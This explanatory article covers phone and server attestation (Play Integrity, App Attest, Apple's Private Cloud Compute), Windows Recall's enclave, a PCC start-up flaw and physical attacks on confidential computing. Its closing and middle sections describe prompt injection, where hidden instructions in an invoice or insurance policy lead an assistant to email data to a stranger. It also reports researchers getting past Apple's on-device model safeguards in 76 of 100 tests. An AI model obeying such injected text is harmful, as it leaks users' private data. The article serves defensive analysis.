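The modified app fails the check because the original developer signs each genuine version with a private key. An attacker who changes the code has to sign it with a different key, so Google would report an unrecognised version. If Google did not trust the phone enough, it might not evaluate the app at all.

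Attestation only works if the server checks the right fields. Google's *Integrity verdicts* warns that an attacker might spoof the app name recorded with the request, so the server should also check the separate verdict about the app. The server also needs a limit on how old a token may be. Guidelines from Germany's interior ministry (BMI) for the country's digital identity wallet propose a range of −1 to +5 minutes, where the negative value allows for clocks that are out of sync.

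### What Play Integrity reports

In Play Integrity, Google is the verifier and the app developer's server is the relying party. Google reports several facts, and the developer decides what to do with them:

| Verdict | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised by Play | The app and certificate match versions distributed by Google Play | Whether the app has security flaws |
| Basic integrity | The device passes basic checks, but may have an unlocked bootloader or an uncertified system | Whether the operating system is trustworthy |
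| Device integrity | The device is genuine and certified | Whether its security updates are recent |
| Strong integrity | On Android 13 and later, the device also has security updates from the last year | Flaws that those updates did not repair |
| Licensed | The user's account got the app from Google Play | Who is holding the phone |

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system. Unlocking it lets the owner install a different system. Since May 2025, the device integrity verdict on Android 13 and later has required hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the system is a certified manufacturer's version, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*.

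The strong verdict requires less on older phones. On Android 12 and earlier, it requires hardware-backed proof of how the phone started, but not a recent security update. An Android 12 phone last updated in 2022 could therefore pass, while an Android 13 phone last updated in March 2024 would fail. Google recommends checking the Android version as well.

Developers can also check whether another running app has permission to capture the screen or control the phone. A bank could use this to detect software that might operate its app. But the verdict shows only that an app has the permission, not whether the app is using it or whether the user wants it to. Google also leaves out accessibility services that have passed an additional review, because a blind customer's screen reader could otherwise be mistaken for spyware.

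Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends different responses to different verdicts instead of a single pass or fail. An assistant could use the verdicts to apply least privilege based on the state of the device. It could answer general questions on any phone, but on a phone with only basic integrity, it could ask for an extra sign-in before searching email and refuse to send money.

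The Android Developers Blog (2025) says that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from Play Integrity, because companies that adopt it probably also spend more on other defences.

### What App Attest reports

Apple's App Attest establishes trust in a key once and then uses that key for later requests. The app creates a key pair in the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the keys. The app then gets a challenge from the developer's server and asks Apple's service to attest to the new key. The server checks that the certificates lead back to Apple, that the challenge is correct and that the key belongs to the developer's app, then stores the public key.

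For a later request, the app puts a fresh challenge in the request data, *r*, and the Secure Enclave signs a value calculated as:

*n* = *H*(*a* ‖ *H*(*r*))

Here *H* is the hash function SHA-256, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and *a* contains a hash of the app's identity and a counter. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* tells developers to accept a request only if its counter is higher than the previous one. If the server last accepted 17 and an attacker resends that request, the server will reject it because its counter is still 17. Changing Sam's address would change *H*(*r*), so the signature would no longer match.

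The developer's server acts as both verifier and relying party. According to *App Attest Validation & Request*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, Apple offers no service that checks the attestation on the developer's behalf. A careless developer could therefore skip the counter check or accept the wrong app identity, even if Apple's part works correctly.

Apple's instructions also list a field for how the app reached the device, such as through the App Store or a test release, and one for the app's version. A developer could use these to refuse an old version with a known flaw. But Apple lists no iPhone field similar to Google's device verdict, so the server gets no explicit confirmation that the operating system is unmodified.

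A user on Apple's forum, in *How does Apple certify the keys and queries of an application*, quotes Apple's claim that a compromised app on "a genuine, unmodified Apple device" can't create valid assertions, the signed requests described above. That claim doesn't cover modified devices, and Apple acknowledges that an attacker might use one compromised device to sign requests for many altered copies of an app. Apple therefore offers a separate measure of how many attested keys a device has. Two or three might come from reinstalling the app, while several hundred would be a good reason to investigate.

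### Which assistants use these services

The public documentation for the major assistants does not appear to name Play Integrity or App Attest as services they use. The closest is OpenAI's *Something went wrong*, a help page about a ChatGPT error, which refers to device integrity checks and warns that modifying a phone's system may cause the error. For iPhones, the page names DeviceCheck, an Apple framework that includes both App Attest and a simpler service, so this does not establish which one ChatGPT uses.

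On Android, the evidence comes from users. In *PlayIntegrity Verification failed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several people report this error on old but unmodified phones. The first poster attributes it to ChatGPT requiring the strong verdict, which is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Minimum requirements for the ChatGPT Android app* lists only a device with Google Play and Android 7.0 or later, so a phone can apparently meet the published requirements and still fail the check.

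Firefox is a clearer example, though it hosts AI features and is not a major assistant itself. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that Firefox for Android can send a Play Integrity token to a Mozilla server that passes requests from features such as Smart Window, Mozilla's AI browsing tool, to outside AI models. The server can use the token to limit each user's usage.

Mozilla has also published iPhone code that uses App Attest for the same server. The code attests a key once, saves the key's name and signs later requests. It puts the parts of each request in a fixed order before hashing them, because a different order would produce a different hash. Mozilla's file on the server's duties requires the server to use each challenge exactly once. However, for later requests, the app's code puts the challenge in a separate field outside the signed data. Apple's counter may therefore matter more for catching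 repeated requests.

Mozilla uses Google Play Integrity in Firefox for Android to keep bots from misusing its expensive servers, according to a statement quoted in *Mozilla Added Google Play Integrity to Firefox for Android*, a Privacy Guides forum thread. People with a Mozilla account do not need the check. If the server refused to work with a compromised phone, that might also help protect the user's private documents, but only as a side effect of a system meant to control costs.

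### The enclave in Windows Recall

A device can pass attestation and become infected with malware an hour later, so sensitive data on it may need its own protection. Windows Recall is an example of such protection and its limits. Recall regularly saves snapshots of the screen on some Windows 11 PCs so that users can search for things they saw earlier. The archive could contain several months of bank statements, private messages and passwords.

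Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. Security researchers soon found that an early version stored text from its snapshots in an ordinary database that other programs could read. Microsoft postponed the launch, redesigned the storage and released Recall more widely in April 2025.

The redesigned version of Recall uses a virtualization-based security enclave, a kind of trusted execution environment designed to prevent the rest of the computer from reading or changing what is inside it. Windows uses the hypervisor to keep ordinary programs, administrators and even the normal Windows kernel out of the enclave's memory. The protection depends on the hypervisor and the enclave's own code working correctly.

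Recall encrypts the snapshots, so a thief who copies the files from the disk gets only encrypted data. The computer's security chip protects the keys. Only code in the enclave can use them, and only after the user has confirmed their identity through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system based on a face, fingerprint or PIN. For example, when a user searches for a payslip they opened in March, Windows Hello confirms that they are present, the enclave finds and decrypts the snapshot, and an ordinary Windows program displays it.

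The payslip has to leave the enclave before anyone can read it. In April 2026, the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that malware running under the user's account could collect decrypted data without breaking the encryption or the enclave. The malware could wait for the user to authorise Recall, then take the data from the program that displayed it. He argued that the protected area ended too early.

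Microsoft replied that Hagenah's demonstration was consistent with the intended protections and did not bypass a security boundary. It added that authorisation expires after a time and Recall limits repeated queries. Microsoft's reply is a reasonable account of how Windows works, since programs running under the same user account can often interfere with each other. Malware running under that account can already take screenshots.

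A screenshot taken today would show only the payslip on screen, while Recall might hold every payslip the user had opened in the last three months, so the archive makes a familiar weakness more valuable to an attacker. Windows could reduce the damage by releasing only the snapshot the user selected, or by asking for another fingerprint before returning many results. Either change would slow down browsing the archive, and malware could still copy whatever appeared on the screen.

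The Windows Hello check confirms that the user agreed to open Recall, but not which program will end up with the data. The malware in Hagenah's demonstration relied on the user's genuine approval, much as the hijacked compiler at Tymshare relied on genuine permission to write to its directory.

### Genuine software can still do harm

Attestation checks identity, so if the accepted version of an assistant has a flaw, every phone running that version can still pass. For example, the vulnerable version of the Claude in Chrome extension was Anthropic's own software, and a signature confirming this would not have stopped a malicious website from sending it commands.

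Injected text is harder still for attestation to detect, because reading the text does not change the program. In the invoice example, a hidden instruction might lead the genuine app to ask to send the invoice to a stranger. The app would calculate a new hash for that request, Google would approve the phone, and the server would find that everything matched, because the signature only protects the request from changes made after the app hashes it.

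The server could do better by also checking the request against something other than the app's identity, such as a list of recipients the user had approved. Attestation would still help ensure that altered software had not changed the request, while the list would limit what the genuine software could do.

An integrity result can also become outdated. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may keep these results for up to 24 hours. If a phone passed at 9 am and malware took control at noon, a service relying on the saved result could trust the phone until the next morning. Google offers verdicts on demand so that developers don't have to save them. But even a fresh verdict describes the device at only one moment, and it may miss an attack that leaves no recognised sign.

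Attackers can also avoid the check if the service offers another way to sign in. OpenAI suggests that people with the device error try signing in through a browser, and users on its forum confirm that this worked. This helps owners of old phones, but it also means that the app's check cannot stop a determined attacker from reaching anything the website offers with weaker checks.

### Who gets shut out

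Google's device verdict depends on certification as well as security, so a fully updated phone running an independent version of Android may fail, while a certified phone with much older updates may pass. Google's *Check & fix Play Protect certification status* lists common reasons for losing certification: an unlocked bootloader, a modified Android system, and rooting, which gives programs full control over the system. Any of these can weaken a phone's security, but people also install other systems for better privacy or to get security updates that the manufacturer no longer provides.

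One ChatGPT user had the latest Android updates through LineageOS, an independent version of Android, but the manufacturer's part of the system was out of date. The browser still worked, but the user lost the advanced voice feature, one of their reasons for paying for ChatGPT.

The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, proposes another method, in which developers use Android's own hardware attestation and add the keys of independent operating systems to their lists of accepted values. Developers could then recognise an official GrapheneOS release without Google's approval. This would help smaller projects less, because each developer would have to learn about them and decide whether to trust them.

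A European alternative called Unified Attestation has not settled the dispute. PiunikaWeb's *GrapheneOS calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott European Unified Attestation* (2026) reports that GrapheneOS sees it as another gatekeeper, which replaces Google's list with one managed by phone vendors. In *Use Android Hardware Attestation instead of Google Play Integrity API*, celenity asked Mozilla to consider hardware attestation as the more open method, and another commenter replied that any remote attestation of consumer devices was unethical.

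In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request a signed token from a browser about the visitor's device and software. An attester, such as the maker of the operating system, would have supplied the token, and the website would have decided whether to trust the visitor.

Websites have a legitimate need to block bots, fake advert views and criminals using stolen accounts. Many already collect details such as a visitor's fonts and screen size to recognise suspicious devices, but these details can also identify people across websites. A signed token containing only a little information might protect privacy better. Defenders could also argue that companies will limit some features to phone apps if the web offers no comparable check.

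Critics, including the browser makers Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, feared that websites would refuse unfamiliar browsers and operating systems. A new browser needs users before it can persuade attesters to approve it, but it would struggle to get them if major websites did not work in it. Sites might also try to use the tokens against people who modified their browsers to block adverts, although the engineers said they did not aim to interfere with extensions.

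One option in the proposal was to withhold tokens from a small share of genuine visitors, to discourage websites from requiring them. If the share were 10%, a shop that blocked everyone without a token would also turn away 10% of its genuine customers with approved browsers, so it would have a strong commercial reason to admit visitors without tokens. But bots could then pass as part of that 10%, which would weaken the protection that websites wanted.

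Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower check for media embedded in Android apps. Mozilla later used Play Integrity for Firefox's AI features, but it does not make browsing depend on the check. OMG! Ubuntu reports that Firefox still runs on uncertified phones. People with those phones can use the AI features by signing in to a Mozilla account.

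## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: checking the server before sending data

Play Integrity and App Attest help a company's server check whether it can trust a phone. When an assistant needs a model too large to run on the device, the phone needs a way to check whether it can trust the server. For example, if a user asks an iPhone to compare two long insurance policies in their email and the phone's own model can't do it, the text has to go to a data centre, where the phone's app sandboxes and permission prompts do not protect it.

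Encrypting the text in transit protects it only until it reaches the server, where the model has to read the policies to compare them. iMessage can keep Apple from reading messages because Apple's servers only pass them on. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read, but *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, says the technique does not yet scale to large language models.

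Most cloud services therefore ask users to trust a promise. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 post introducing the system (PCC), describes how an honest company can break such a promise by accident. A new software version may log more than the old one, or an engineer may record thousands of requests while tracing a fault. Apple designed PCC so that the phone checks a server's software before sending it data.

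### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system:

- **Stateless computation.** A server may use personal data only to answer the request, and may not keep any of it afterwards, even in logs.
- **Enforceable guarantees.** Technical limits have to protect the data, without relying on outside equipment such as the load balancers that share out requests between servers.
- **No privileged runtime access.** Apple's own engineers must have no way round the protections, even during an outage.
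- **Non-targetability.** An attacker must not be able to go after one person's data without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
- **Verifiable transparency.** Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same version.

Apple meets the third requirement mainly by leaving certain features out of the servers. They have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to type commands on a distant machine, and no general-purpose logging. Only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance can leave a server.

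Statelessness is harder to guarantee. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that no cryptographic protocol can make a server delete a request it has read. PCC therefore relies on software that deletes each request after answering it and regularly recycles the memory it used. The server's Secure Enclave also generates new random keys for the data volume whenever the server restarts, which makes anything left on that volume unreadable. These protections depend on the server running the right software, which the phone's check is meant to establish.

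### One request, from the phone to the answer

In the insurance example, the phone builds a request from the user's question, the text of the two policies, the name of the requested model and some settings. It also uses single-use credentials, based on RSA blind signatures, to show that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose phone it is.

In the basic version of that scheme, Apple publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All the arithmetic is done on remainders after division by *N*. The phone picks a token *t* and a random number *r*, and sends Apple *t* × *r*ᵉ. Apple signs this by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *t*ᵈ × *r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen.

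With toy values of *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *t* = 5 and *r* = 2, Apple receives 7 and returns 28, and the phone ends up with 14. Apple can later confirm that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. It has no record linking the 5 or the 14 to the phone that sent the 7.

The request then travels through a relay that another company runs, so Apple's servers don't see the phone's internet address. A load balancer suggests a small group of PCC servers that are likely to be free. The phone checks each server's certificate and its attestation, which contains a signed measurement of the software. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) writes the general form of this test as:

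*A*(*B*) = VerifyAttestation(*m*(*B*)) ∧ *m*(*B*) ∈ *L*

Here *B* is the server's software, *m*(*B*) is its measurement and *L* is a public transparency log. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the signature must be valid and the log must already contain that measurement.

Apple can add releases to the log but cannot remove one without detection. Logs of this kind usually combine the hashes of the entries in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single value remains. Changing an old entry would change that value. In a log of 1,024 releases, a phone would need only ten hashes to confirm that a particular release is included.

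The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass the check can decrypt it. One of them decrypts the policies, runs the model, returns the comparison and deletes the data.

| Step | What it prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use credential | Apple linking the request to an account | The policies contain the user's name |
| Relay | PCC learning the phone's internet address | The relay's operator shares it with Apple |
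| Small group of servers | One compromised server decrypting most requests | It can still decrypt a few |
| Check against the log | A server running secret software | The published software has a flaw |
| Encryption to approved servers | Load balancers reading the request | Somebody extracts a server's key |
| Deletion | Theft of old requests | Malicious code copies the data first |

Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits an attacker's choice of victims more than it limits the number of victims. If an attacker controlled one of 1,000 servers, and phones encrypted each request for five of them chosen at random, the attacker could decrypt 0.5% of requests. For someone who made 200 requests in a month, the chance that the attacker could decrypt at least one would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. But an attacker who wanted a particular politician's requests would have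 to wait until one happened to be encrypted for the server they controlled.

### Who could still cheat

The relay protects the user only if its operator does not collude with Apple. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on systems of this type, Apple uses Fastly and Cloudflare. If they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and steer that person's requests to a compromised server. Both companies would risk a lot of other business by doing so, but the protection depends on their incentives and contracts.

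Apple makes the phone that performs the check, certifies its own servers, signs their software and publishes the log, which puts it in a strong position to cheat. But to cheat through the servers' software, it would have to put the malicious release in the log, where the evidence would remain.

Researchers might have to wait to read that release, because Apple promised only to publish each one within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out. A malicious release could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. The log is a good deterrent for a company that would face the consequences of being caught later, but it doesn't protect people whose data the server has already copied.

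### What changed on Google's servers

On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres. Apple had built its new models with Google, using technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use" (where the model calls functions to complete a task), needed NVIDIA's graphics processors. Apple's own servers continue to handle other requests.

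The new servers use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and isolates it from the software that runs the rest of the computer. This should prevent a cloud company from reading its customers' data. Intel's version is called TDX, and NVIDIA supplies Blackwell processors with a similar feature. Google Cloud adds its Titan chip as a root of trust for its infrastructure.

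| | Apple's own servers | Servers at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Apple's | Intel's and NVIDIA's |
| Roots of trust | Apple's Secure Enclave | At least two independent vendors' for the riskiest components |
| Record of hardware | Imaging of components during manufacture, and a certificate for each server | An append-only ledger of all the hardware |
| Who approves the software | Apple | Apple |
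| Who runs the building | Apple | Google |

Apple counts everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, including the host's operating system, and applies the same rules on transparency and privileged access to all of it. Companies usually promote confidential computing as a way to shrink the trusted computing base, because the customer no longer has to trust the cloud company's own software. Apple decided not to rely on that because someone who controls the software outside a protected virtual machine may still learn its secrets through a side channel, such as the time an operation takes.

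This description is more candid than the usual one, and the design is probably safer, but more components have to work correctly. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* similarly argues that the extension adds independent hardware roots but also more vendors, firmware and supply chains that users must trust. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple repeated its original privacy promise even though these servers lack its Secure Enclave.

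The hardware ledger addresses one of the new risks. If somebody replaced a network card with one that copied traffic, the new card should not match Apple's record. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple tracks the physical components independently instead of relying on Google's attestation. The ledger would be less useful against somebody who left the listed components in place and attached a probe to them.

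Apple also requires software attestation to rely on roots of trust from two vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A thief who extracted an Intel signing key could forge Intel's evidence but would still need to forge the other vendor's. The rule gives less protection against Google than against a thief, because Google makes the Titan chip and also runs the data center. If a component relied on Titan and Intel, a dishonest Google would only need to forge Intel's evidence.

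### How much was finished by autumn

Apple said in June that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview. It did not say which protections were missing at the start, and it does not appear to have announced since that the set is complete. As of mid-July, Apple's security blog had no later post on PCC.

Apple also promised to update its PCC Security Guide with details of the Google servers later in the year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' documents, recorded a large expansion of the guide on 7 July, but its copy of the new contents list has no chapter named after Google Cloud. It logged a smaller change on 14 August, and that was still the latest version in its copy of 21 October (ConductAtlas, *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*). The contents list is weak evidence, because a chapter with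 a general title could cover the Google servers. But the promised details had apparently not appeared by 21 October, although NVIDIA had said in June that its processors were already in use.

The July guide gives more detail about agents. One chapter describes an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", so some information carries over from one request to the next. This is hard to avoid in a conversation, but it is less strict than deleting everything after each answer, and users would need to know how long the connection lasts.

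Apple also describes transitive trust, in which PCC servers check each other's attestations on behalf of the phone. If the insurance task needed three servers, the phone could check one, which would then check the other two. This reduces the phone's work, but a mistake in the first server's checking code could expose the policies to a machine that the phone would have rejected.

### What outsiders can inspect

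Apple gives outside researchers unusually good access to PCC. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (Apple, October 2024) describes a Virtual Research Environment that runs PCC's server software on a Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can download each release, confirm that the log is consistent, send requests to a demonstration model and modify the software. Apple also publishes the source code of some important parts and offers up to $1 million for an attack that runs code of the attacker's choice through a user's request. Users can review a record, kept on their own device, of the server software the device has relied on.

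flyingpenguin complains that PCC has no reproducible build, meaning that outsiders cannot compile the published source and get exactly the program that Apple runs. This is a fair criticism of the source code, but the phone checks the finished programs, and Apple publishes those too. Researchers can analyse them directly, although this takes much longer than reading source code. For the Google servers, Apple has promised the finished programs, research tools, and access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme.

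The research environment can't fully reproduce the production servers because Apple had to adapt the kernel and boot process to run in a virtual machine. Testing on a Mac also reveals little about who has physical access to the servers. Apple has separately commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that provisions them. The audit is useful, but users have to trust the auditor's findings, whereas the phone can check the server software itself.

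### A start-up flaw that attestation did not detect

In 2026, a researcher named Drinor used Apple's research environment to find a serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains how the flaw worked. When a PCC server starts, a program called darwin-init downloads and unpacks the packages that contain the rest of the system. The program runs as root, with full control over the machine's files, before the normal protections are active.

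Darwin-init determined how to unpack a package from its first four bytes. Tar archives, a common format, have their identifying mark at byte 257, so darwin-init passed them to a general-purpose function, which used the file names inside without checking them. In a file name, ".." means "go up one folder". The package's temporary folder was four levels below /var, so a file named "../../../../db/settings" would end up in /var/db instead of the temporary folder.

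Two checks could have stopped this. One was a validation function, but it was empty in Apple's published source code. The other compared the package with an expected hash, but the hash was optional, so an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could leave it out. The archive still had to contain a valid package, because the server would not finish starting if an installation failed.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that Drinor planted a configuration file for splunkloggingd, the program Apple uses to filter what the servers log, and redirected its output to a machine he controlled. The logs showed which app had made a request, how long the prompt was and how quickly the model answered. The article does not list any prompt text among the exposed data.

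The article also reports that attestation did not cover the planted file. PCC measured the approved software but not files on the writable data volume, even though those files could change how the software behaved. In the notation above, *m*(*B*) was the same for a clean server and an altered one, so both would have passed the phone's test.

According to the description Apple supplied for MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker in a "privileged network position" might be able to leak sensitive information, and release 5E290.3 fixes the problem with better validation. The description does not mention attestation, so that part of the account rests on Sentry's research. Sentry's account is consistent with Apple's 2024 design, though, because Apple promised that attestation would include all the code on a server, and a logging configuration is data. Apple also does not say whether the fix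 extended attestation to such files or only stopped this way of planting them.

CISA gave the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 and had no record of anyone exploiting it. Drinor tested it only in the research environment. Apple paid him $150,000, the most it had offered in 2024 for reports of attacks that could expose sensitive information about users from a privileged network position, which suggests that it took the report seriously. The case also counts in favour of Apple's transparency, because an outsider with a Mac found a flaw that Apple's reviewers had missed.

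### Physical attacks on protected servers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel's and AMD's server processors. They placed a device between the processor and its memory chips and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. With stolen attestation keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The equipment cost less than $1,000. Two other attacks that autumn, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used devices attached to a server's memory.

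Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to prevent attacks by people with physical access. That limit is defensible for a processor maker, since a customer can lock the server room, but it is harder to defend for a service whose customers want protection from the server's owner. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security blog whose author supports the technology, says its list of known vulnerabilities grows every year.

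Apple's 2024 design considers attackers who can physically reach the servers, so Apple has to add protections against them. On its own hardware, it relies on tamper switches and inspections. On Google's hardware, the second root of trust should make it much harder to pass off a fake server as a real one. But someone who attached a probe to a genuine, listed server would not need to fake anything, because both vendors' evidence would be correct. Apple keeps the servers' keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, which makes a software attack harder but might not protect against a device that reads the server's physical memory. The remaining protections are Google's guards and the rule that any one server can decrypt only a small share of requests.

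### Google's and WhatsApp's private servers

Two other companies run similar systems. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests too demanding for the models on its phones, and WhatsApp's Private Processing lets people use AI on encrypted messages, for example to summarise unread ones.

| | What the user's device checks | Main evidence available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Server certificates, and attested software that matches the public log | The finished programs, some source code and a research environment |
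| Google | Attestation from the server that receives the request | Published digests and an outside review |
| WhatsApp | Attestation, compared with a ledger that an outside company keeps | A published audit |

NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed selected parts of Google's system, including the source code of the server that receives requests, the relay that hides users' addresses and the checks on the transparency log. It also examined whether crash reports could leak private data. eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* reports that researchers welcomed Google's publication of cryptographic digests but noted that Google controls the infrastructure. A digest is a hash, so outsiders can use it to confirm that two copies of a program match, but not to learn what the program does with the data it receives.

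Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that compromised the design's privacy, all of which Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed. The auditors concluded that "every unmeasured input" can become a vulnerability. The flaw in Apple's start-up program was similar, since the phone checked the software but not a file that controlled it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that the auditors found a fault in how Meta used its relay, which could have revealed who sent a request.

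Apple gives outside researchers the most material to inspect. That doesn't show its software has fewer flaws, and the professional auditors of WhatsApp's system had the advantage of finding problems before any user sent a message. But an audit covers one version, while outside researchers can inspect each new release of Apple's system. This matters because the system gained agents and a second company's data centres in a single summer.

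### A private server with a misled assistant

Checking the server, like checking the phone, does not protect against instructions hidden in a document. If one of the two insurance policies contained an instruction to email the user's policy number to a stranger, the assistant could follow it even if every check passed and the server deleted everything as Apple promised.

Apple's models are vulnerable to this sort of manipulation. AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* reports that researchers at RSAC used specially worded prompts and disguised characters to get past the safeguards of the smaller model that runs on Apple's devices in 76 of 100 tests. The researchers did not test PCC.

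If a document misleads the assistant into trying to send an email, the phone has to stop it, either by giving the assistant no way to send email through an app or by asking for a confirmation that the user refuses. If the email does go out, the mistake is harder to investigate because PCC protects privacy by keeping no copy of the prompt or the answer. Any record of which document misled the assistant would have to be on the phone.
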